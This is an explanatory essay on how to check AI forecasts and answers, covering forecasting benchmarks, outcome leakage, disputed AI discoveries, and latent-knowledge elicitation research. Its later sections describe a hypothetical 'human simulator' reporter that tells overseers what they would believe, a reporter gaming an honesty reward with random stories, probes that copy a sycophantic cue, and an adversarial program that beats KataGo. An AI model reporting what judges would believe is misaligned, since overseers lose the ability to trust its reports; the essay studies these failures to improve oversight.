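The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on short-range questions, as far as the available samples can show. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still reported a clear lead for the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample.

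By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a test of whether the two were equally accurate, the top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values of 0.14 to 0.16. P-values this high mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the systems were equally accurate. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly about different events.

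Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are easy to verify. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by April, because more questions had resolved. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if developers keep submitting systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

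Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. These questions pose a different problem, because most entrants receive that price, ten days old, along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether 527 entries improved on the price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on an index where, according to Epoch AI, an uninformed guess scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it unchanged.

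A good score on these questions may come more from the market price than from the model. This doesn't undermine the claim of parity, because the superforecasters saw the price too. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, and each beat it when its test is considered alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

Metaculus hides the forecasts of its professionals, called Pros, from the bots so the bots can't copy them. After each tournament, it compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the best bots on the questions they share. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores for every season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

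| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance, but the latest seasons can't show who is ahead. In spring 2026, the teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37. By the sample-size formula, a tournament like that has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 5 points or more. The summer gap was smaller, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the comparison was less precise than in spring.

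Individual results were a little better for people. Four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots have also won open competitions. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds such systems, describes Cup results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

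Models do much worse when they can't look anything up. Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or prices. On the more recent half, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.216. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate than the older Opus 4.1. The best tournament bots search the news extensively, so much of their skill may come from research, although the questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

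### Testing on past events

Waiting is slow, so developers often test AI forecasters on events that have already happened. They give a bot only the information available on some past date, compare its forecasts with the known outcomes, change the bot and run it again. This lets them score in an afternoon a thousand questions that would take months to resolve. The Hindustan Times article notes that a human forecaster's memory can't be wiped for such a test.

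Waiting for outcomes only works if they haven't leaked to the model. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaks, but the outcomes of 5% of the events have leaked and it predicts those almost perfectly. Its measured score falls to 0.19, which looks like an improvement of 0.01. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make this false improvement look more certain.

Outcomes can leak in several ways. The model may have read about the event in its training data, and a search tool may return an article written afterwards or an old page that someone has since updated. The questions themselves can also give outcomes away. If someone writes them from later news reports, a question about whether an obscure minister will resign suggests that the minister did. Telling the model to ignore what it knows isn't enough, since research cited by Li and colleagues found that a model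 told to do this doesn't answer as it would if it really didn't know.

Yuan and colleagues split the data for their reconciler by date to guard against leaks. Every training question had resolved before March 2026. They used questions from March and April to choose settings, and tested the reconciler on questions published from 10 May onwards, after the release of the model they had trained. They also restricted web searches to articles published before each question. This restriction relies on websites dating their articles correctly, but the other precautions don't.

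Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as safely beyond the training data of all four Claude models. But according to their own table, Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January 2026, so the model could have read about outcomes from the second half of 2025, and its score isn't a clean test of forecasting. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it scored 0.189 and Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025, scored 0.183.

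Repeated testing can mislead developers even without a leak. If they try fifty versions of a bot on the same past questions and keep the best, they will partly select for luck. Forecasting live events avoids both problems. Yang and colleagues do this in Prophet Arena, where models commit to their forecasts at scheduled times before each event resolves.

### Prediction followed by experiment

In science, researchers can often produce the outcome instead of waiting for it. A model predicts the result of an experiment, and researchers then run the experiment.

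In August 2026, Anthropic published such a test of Claude's ability to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Enterprise DNA (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the laboratory confirmed that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. That is about 27%, compared with 10–15% in typical current work. Because the count includes the failures, someone who receives another design for a similar target knows it has roughly a one in four chance of binding. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the proteins would make a useful drug.

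Since 1994, structural biologists have run a stricter test, a contest called CASP that is held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose three-dimensional shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, or are about to measure. Contestants receive each protein's sequence of amino acids and submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020, and it could hardly have copied the answers, because they weren't public.

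Anthropic's enzyme discovery of September 2026 had no such protection. The company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five known examples. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic reported that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

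Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also used Claude for much of that work and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. Both groups had used the same data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence.

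NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Claude could also have come across part of the answer elsewhere. In 2023, a company Mestre had advised filed for a patent covering the enzymes, and patent applications usually become public after 18 months. Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only the discovery of the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had also found the pattern, more than a year earlier.

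Nobody yet knows what the system does, though laboratory work can still establish it. Even then, the result would not show whether Claude found the pattern without help. Someone deciding how far to trust Claude's next discovery needs to know whether it had help with this one, because next time there may be no researcher who has already shared the answer.

### Showing that a prediction was independent

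Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the agents found the pattern. To establish independence, a developer would have to keep several records and let an outsider inspect them.

| Record | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A dated copy of the prediction | The developer changed it after seeing the result |
| The model's version and its training data, including any user conversations | The model learned the answer in training |
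| All prompts, examples and corrections by people | Someone steered the model towards the answer |
| Every search and every document retrieved | The model found the answer online |
| All attempts, including abandoned ones | One of many guesses came true by luck |
| Who knew the result, and from what date | The answer reached the developer informally |

A developer who wants to keep a prediction secret can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. Once the developer reveals the prediction, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But a hash doesn't show how many other predictions the developer recorded, so a developer could record a hundred and reveal only the one that came true.

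In a disputed case like this one, Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre began sharing his results. If the older model found the same pattern, his conversations could not have been the source. If it didn't find the pattern, that would prove little, since an older model might just be less capable.

### Outcomes that come too late or not at all

Some outcomes are years away. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Until then, an evaluator can only use substitutes, such as checking whether the forecast contradicts the system's other forecasts. Even in 2040 there may be no clear answer because, according to the system's own answer, the country doesn't routinely count colds across the whole population.

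Other forecasts change the outcome. Suppose a system gives a dam an 80% chance of failing within a year, the owners repair it, and it holds. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better, while a careless forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. Excluding repaired dams would also make the scoring unfair, because owners repair the ones that look most dangerous. The system can instead forecast the chance of failure without repairs, but a scorer can check that forecast only if nobody repairs the dam.

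A decision can also prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 400 of 1,000 loan applicants because a system predicts that 30% of those 400 would default. If the real figure is 10%, the bank will never find out, and the system's record on the other 600 may look excellent. To check the prediction, the bank could lend to 40 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. It should see about 12 defaults if the system is right and about 4 if the real figure is 10%. Random exceptions are harder to justify when a court is deciding whether to release someone who may be dangerous.

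Decision-makers often want to know what would happen under each option, and AI forecasters may be worse at these questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the election. Even a correct answer would not show the election's effect on the market. If a party tends to win when the economy is already weak, bad years will follow its victories even if its policies do no harm.

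To separate the two, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens in both versions.

Sometimes an outcome arrives promptly but depends on too many decisions to show whether any one of them was good. The result of a chess game is an example. Playing many games from the position with a doubtful move and from the position without it would help. But if the move lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 48%, and there are no draws, it takes about 9,800 games from each position to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When a company follows an AI system's advice on a hundred matters and then has a good year, it is just as hard to tell which advice helped.

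Finally, success at forecasting weeks or months ahead may not carry over to forecasting decades ahead. Even the best human forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Almost all the evidence about AI systems comes from questions that resolved within a year. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, but it covers only human forecasters.

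Forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, but this approach may also fail where the world is changing quickly. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. One surprise at 5% is not strong evidence against a forecaster, but Astral Codex Ten says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Because advances in AI tend to come together, some experts count all these misses as one large error, which would make them much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

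According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. The forecasts could be checked immediately against decades of known outcomes. Like any test on past events, this one would need protection against leaks, because a single sentence in the training data about how a war ended could spoil many of its questions.

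## Wrong answers that stay consistent

A surveyor whose measuring tape has stretched by 2% will still draw a consistent map. Every measured distance is about 2% too short, so the sides of each triangle fit together and the angles add up to 180°. Comparing the measurements with each other can't reveal the error, but checking one against a distance known from another source would.

Wrong forecasts can fit together in the same way. Take two events, A and B, and four questions about them:

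| Question | Correct probability | Each answer subtracted from 1 | Another false set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A system that always reports the probability of the opposite event gives the answers in the third column. It passes the negation test, because its 0.2 for A and 0.8 for "not A" add up to 1. But it fails the rule for "A and B", because "A and B" can't have a probability of 0.4 if A has a probability of only 0.2.

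The answers in the last column pass every check. "A and B" is less likely than either event, "A or B" is more likely than either, and 0.2 + 0.3 equals 0.1 + 0.4. A system would give these answers if it mistook each event for its opposite but otherwise reasoned correctly. If the probabilities in the second column are right, its expected Brier score on the four questions is 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50% and the 0.175 for the correct answers.

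Infinitely many sets of wrong answers are consistent. For events A and B, either both happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither does. The correct answers come from giving these cases 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the false ones from giving them 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Any other split of 100% among the four cases also gives answers that obey the laws of probability, so no bettor could make a guaranteed profit from them.

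Suppose a check's result depends only on which relations the answers satisfy. If the correct answers and a false set both satisfy all of them, the check must either accept both or reject both. Adding a relation helps only if the false set violates it.

A consistency check is weaker when more sets of false answers satisfy the relations it tests. A false matrix product has almost no chance of passing 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, but far more sets of false forecasts can satisfy the relations between forecasts. The practical question is whether a real system would ever produce a false set that passes.

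### Reporting what a judge would believe

A model's wrong answers could stay consistent if it learned to say what people would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery, using plans too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. But a video can look fine because a robber has tampered with the camera or left a fake diamond behind.

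A model that predicts the video accurately must have calculated that the robber will do this. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the model's internal calculations. They train it on simple scenes where people can be sure what happened, hoping it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't judge.

At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the model has worked out, in terms that people understand. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy:

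| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | No | Yes |
| Is there a copy on the pedestal? | Yes | No |
| Has anyone taken the diamond? | Yes | No |

Both columns are consistent. The two reporters give identical answers in the simple training scenes, so training does not favour the translator. Labelling mistakes would favour the simulator. If the people who write the training answers mislabel 20 of 1,000 scenes, a perfect translator matches 98% of their labels, while a perfect simulator matches all of them.

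Real people contradict themselves, so consistency checks might catch a simulator that copied them faithfully. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising such contradictions. For example, people could compare two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with invisible tampering. A simulator would report tampering only in the first, which might look suspicious. However, a reporter trained to pass these comparisons could learn to give false answers that are more consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

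They say this argument is far from conclusive. Keeping a false story consistent across many scenes might take much more computation than translating information already in the model, and training could then favour honest answers. Nobody has shown that this holds for every model.

Other ways of favouring the translator have similar weaknesses. A simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks normal, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being any more honest. It could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a different story each time from those that fit the video.

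### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers use unsupervised elicitation to try to draw out what a model takes to be true without any labelled examples. This directly tests the limit of consistency checks, because without labels a method needs another way to choose among consistent sets of answers.

The best-known early method is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried on six language models. It works as follows:

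1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations, the numbers that its network calculates internally.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference caused by the words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each statement into a probability that it is true.

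If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of p⁺ and the "No" statement p⁻, the training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, since otherwise a probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
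| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same perfect score. Burns and colleagues evaluated their method using whichever direction was more accurate, which requires an answer key. They suggest that conjunctions could be used to choose the direction without one. This might work because reversing every answer breaks the rule for "A and B", but a false set like the one in the last column would still pass.

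Averaged over ten datasets and the five models that had not trained on them, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to make mistakes. Adding a series of wrong answers to the prompt lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

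### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a perfect score on the CCS formula doesn't mean the answers are true. Any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains the letter k, gets a perfect score when p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For 20 questions there are 2²⁰ such rules, so more than a million different sets of answers get a perfect score.

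The proof doesn't show that training would find one of these rules, or that a simple probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took film reviews and added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. Without the added words, CCS and two other unsupervised methods usually learned to tell whether a review was positive. With the words added, all three methods did no better than chance at this. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead.

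In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This looks like a small version of the human simulator, though Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation, that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

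Another experiment avoided that ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, and did well on every other subject. The other two methods mostly gave correct answers.

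Consistency may not have contributed much to the success of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that principal component analysis (PCA) made similar predictions, even though it doesn't use consistency and just finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Both methods probably find whatever stands out most in the activations, which in ordinary datasets is often the correct answer.

### Labels that predict each other

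Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely more on the model's own sense of which answers belong together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, labels a whole set of statements true or false and gives the labels a score:

U = α · Σ log P(label i | statement i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The constant α sets how much this predictability counts relative to contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to one arithmetic problem as true.

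Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, but only four of these make exactly one statement in each opposing pair true. All four are logically consistent, but the model's existing concept of "harmless" makes the labels false, true, false, true the most predictable. A large dataset has too many possible labellings to try them all, so the method starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, resolves any contradictions and usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

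The results were much better than those of CCS. The last column shows what the same models achieved after prompting or training with external labels.

| Task | Internal coherence maximisation | CCS | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school arithmetic problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
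| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | – | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog posts come closest to a superhuman task, since people identified the blogger's gender correctly only about 60% of the time. The method drew out an ability that they did not have. Wen and colleagues could measure this because the bloggers had stated their gender.

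They also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and counted the poem that mentions the sun as the better one in each pair. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better. Internal coherence maximisation did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent, and easy to predict once the model had seen a few. But so would labels based on some ordinary idea of a good poem, and nothing in the search favoured the sun.

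This result helps explain the method's successes, which occur when the labels most natural to the model are also correct. Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rules often left the best results unchanged, though it made the method more likely to give every statement the same label. The good results came mostly from concepts the model already had. If a model has learned a misconception as a natural part of some subject, the method could select that misconception.

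### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard datasets may make unsupervised methods look better than they are in practice. In February 2026, they tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They didn't run internal coherence maximisation, but they included a method that uses less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. Earlier work had found that the two methods produced similarly accurate labels.

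In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This cue for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing the tense of one solution changed it by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that an authority's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation or grammar.

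The same problem occurred with real statements, without an added cue. In their prompt, Canavan and colleagues asked whether comments by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, but most methods sorted the comments by political leaning.

Their other tests changed the mix of examples. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have a collection that is nearly all safe. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them ranked safe commands above malicious ones more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A probe trained on unrelated questions with known answers reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic.

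No technique did reliably well on all three kinds of test. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no known answers to check against.

### The blind spot in Go programs

A system can also make a consistent error while performing far better than any person. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than the best human players, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. In late 2022 and early 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program lost to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

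In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe and did not defend it until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

Games between copies of KataGo were unlikely to reveal the error, because both copies rated such rings as safe and neither tried to capture one. Rotating or reflecting the board would probably not have revealed it either, because a rotated or reflected ring is still a ring. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, though much less often, so comparing programs would have given only a partial warning. A deliberate search for weaknesses exposed the error, and the rules of Go, which determine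 who has won, confirmed it. A similar search on a medical question would have no such rules to confirm that the system was wrong.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on positions built to resemble the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

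### Adding a few known answers

A labelled anchor is a question with a known answer. Researchers include anchors to rule out sets of answers that are consistent but false. Learning that A happened is strong evidence against the set that gives it a probability of 0.2. With yes-or-no questions, an anchor rules out every set that gets it wrong. The table shows the chance that a false set matches all the anchors, assuming the anchors are a random sample of the questions people can answer.

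| How the false answers arise | Share correct on questions people can answer | Match all 10 anchors | Match all 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow an unrelated feature, such as "Banana" or "Shed" | 50% | 0.1% | <0.1% |
| They contain a misconception that affects 5% of these questions | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| They report what people believe | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few anchors are enough to rule out unrelated features and to decide which direction of a CCS probe means "true". But no number of anchors can rule out a human simulator, because people write the labels. If each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, requiring a perfect match even favours the simulator, since the true answers would have only a 13% chance of matching all 100 labels.

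The anchors must also come from the right subjects. Alice was wrong only about companies, so questions about animals and films would have missed the problem, however many were asked. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on labelled comparisons between numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, but it still sorted politicians' statements by political leaning. Comparisons between numbers have no political leaning, so training on them couldn't make the probe ignore it.

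Anchors worked better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with Bob.

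They scored each probe on a scale where 0% is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's false answers and 100% is that of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method with labels averaged 75%. CCS scored 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including those on which the model gave Bob's answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing examples on which the model was known to be truthful.

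The probes could have learned to predict what the model was about to say, because on Alice's questions this matched the correct answer. In the network's middle layers, they mostly tracked the correct answer instead, which is encouraging evidence against the worst case Christiano and colleagues described. But Mallen and colleagues had taught these models correct answers under Alice's name and false ones under Bob's, which may separate the correct answer from the model's output more cleanly than ordinary training does. People could also still label Bob's hard questions.

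*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to get answers that people can't label. During training, a developer uses evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. The developer later asks the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might learn from the range of evaluators that better ones are harder to fool. Above the level of the best real evaluator, however, the developer would have no reference points to show whether the model had become more truthful or only more convincing.

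### Other models and many probes

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can expose a consistent set of wrong answers that only the first model gives. The comparison misses misconceptions that both models learned from the same texts, and measured error correlations show that these are common even between models from different companies.

Comparing models may be especially weak against human simulators. Christiano and colleagues note that a direct translator has to fit the internal workings of one particular model, while a simulator needs little more than the video and an understanding of people. Simulators built on very different models could therefore agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would not be independent confirmation, because they would all be reporting the same human belief.

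Researchers can also look for several candidate truths inside one model. Collin Burns, the lead developer of CCS, has argued that few features of a model behave like truth, so it may be possible to list them all and pick out the right one. With 1,000 candidates, ten anchors could be enough if each eliminated half of those remaining. Farquhar and colleagues expect far more candidates. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent. Even with a short list, anchors couldn't settle which of the last two candidates was right if they differed only on questions that nobody can answer.

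Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes. One version gave each probe a vote according to whether it tended to agree with the others, and another gave more weight to probes that did well on easy labelled questions. On the political statements, combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning. Across all the tests, though, combining probes helped only partly. It can average out the quirks of individual probes, but it can't remove a misleading feature that most of them pick up.

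### What a probe can't find

Evidence from inside a model helps most when the model has computed the correct answer but outputs a different one. Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions, so that it could flag unusual activations. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, it rated Bob's as more unusual about 95% of the time, even though its training included no examples of false answers. In practice, a detector like this might also flag honest answers to unfamiliar questions, and someone would have to decide how unusual an answer's activations must be before it is flagged.

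Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgment, as long as it makes different mistakes. It would then flag some errors that those sources miss. But a probe can only read what the model has represented. If KataGo's network had never learned that rings of stones can be captured, no probe could have read that fact from its activations.

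## Measuring how much the checks miss

Software testers measure how many faults their tests miss by adding faults on purpose. In mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed in 1971, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as an "and" replaced with an "or". If at least one test fails on 45 of 50 altered copies, the tests have caught 90% of the planted faults.

An evaluator can measure how often a check on AI answers misses errors by taking answers known to be correct, putting an error into some of them and running the check on the whole set. This gives a detection rate without an answer key for the questions the check will eventually face, but the evaluator has to assume that the check works equally well on those questions.

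### What 60 planted errors show

Suppose a check misses a share m of errors like the planted ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 60 is

(1 − m)⁶⁰

If the check catches all 60 planted errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 5% of such errors, because a check that misses 4.9% of them has only a 5% chance of catching all 60. A single miss raises that limit to 7.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 planted errors with no misses.

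Testing the check on unaltered answers matters too, because a check that rejects everything catches every planted error. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws, but the critiques could also report problems that didn't exist.

Some changes don't introduce an error. In a program that handles whole numbers, replacing "n > 5" with "n ≥ 6" has no effect, and changing "500 milligrams" to "0.5 grams" in a medical answer leaves the dose the same. If the evaluator counts these as missed errors, the check looks worse than it is. Someone therefore has to confirm that each change introduces a real error, which is harder to do in more difficult subjects.

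Pairs of incompatible answers can reveal some of the errors a check misses, even when nobody knows the right answer. If a system answers 12, the evaluator can write a rival version that argues for 13 and submit the two separately. At most one can be right, so a check that accepts both has missed at least one error. If it accepts both versions for 30 out of 200 answers, it has missed at least 30 errors.

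Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. If a check catches 45 of 60 planted errors (75%) and 30 natural ones in the same material, those 30 are probably about 75% of the natural errors. The total would then be about 40, with about 10 still undiscovered. This estimate only works if natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

### Hiding known answers from the judge

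Evaluators can test a check on natural errors by using questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who can't do the task reliably, try to get good answers out of the model without help from the experts. The experts then grade the results.

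In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. People chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from the MMLU exam, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people had five minutes to consult.

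| | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts or unhurried readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

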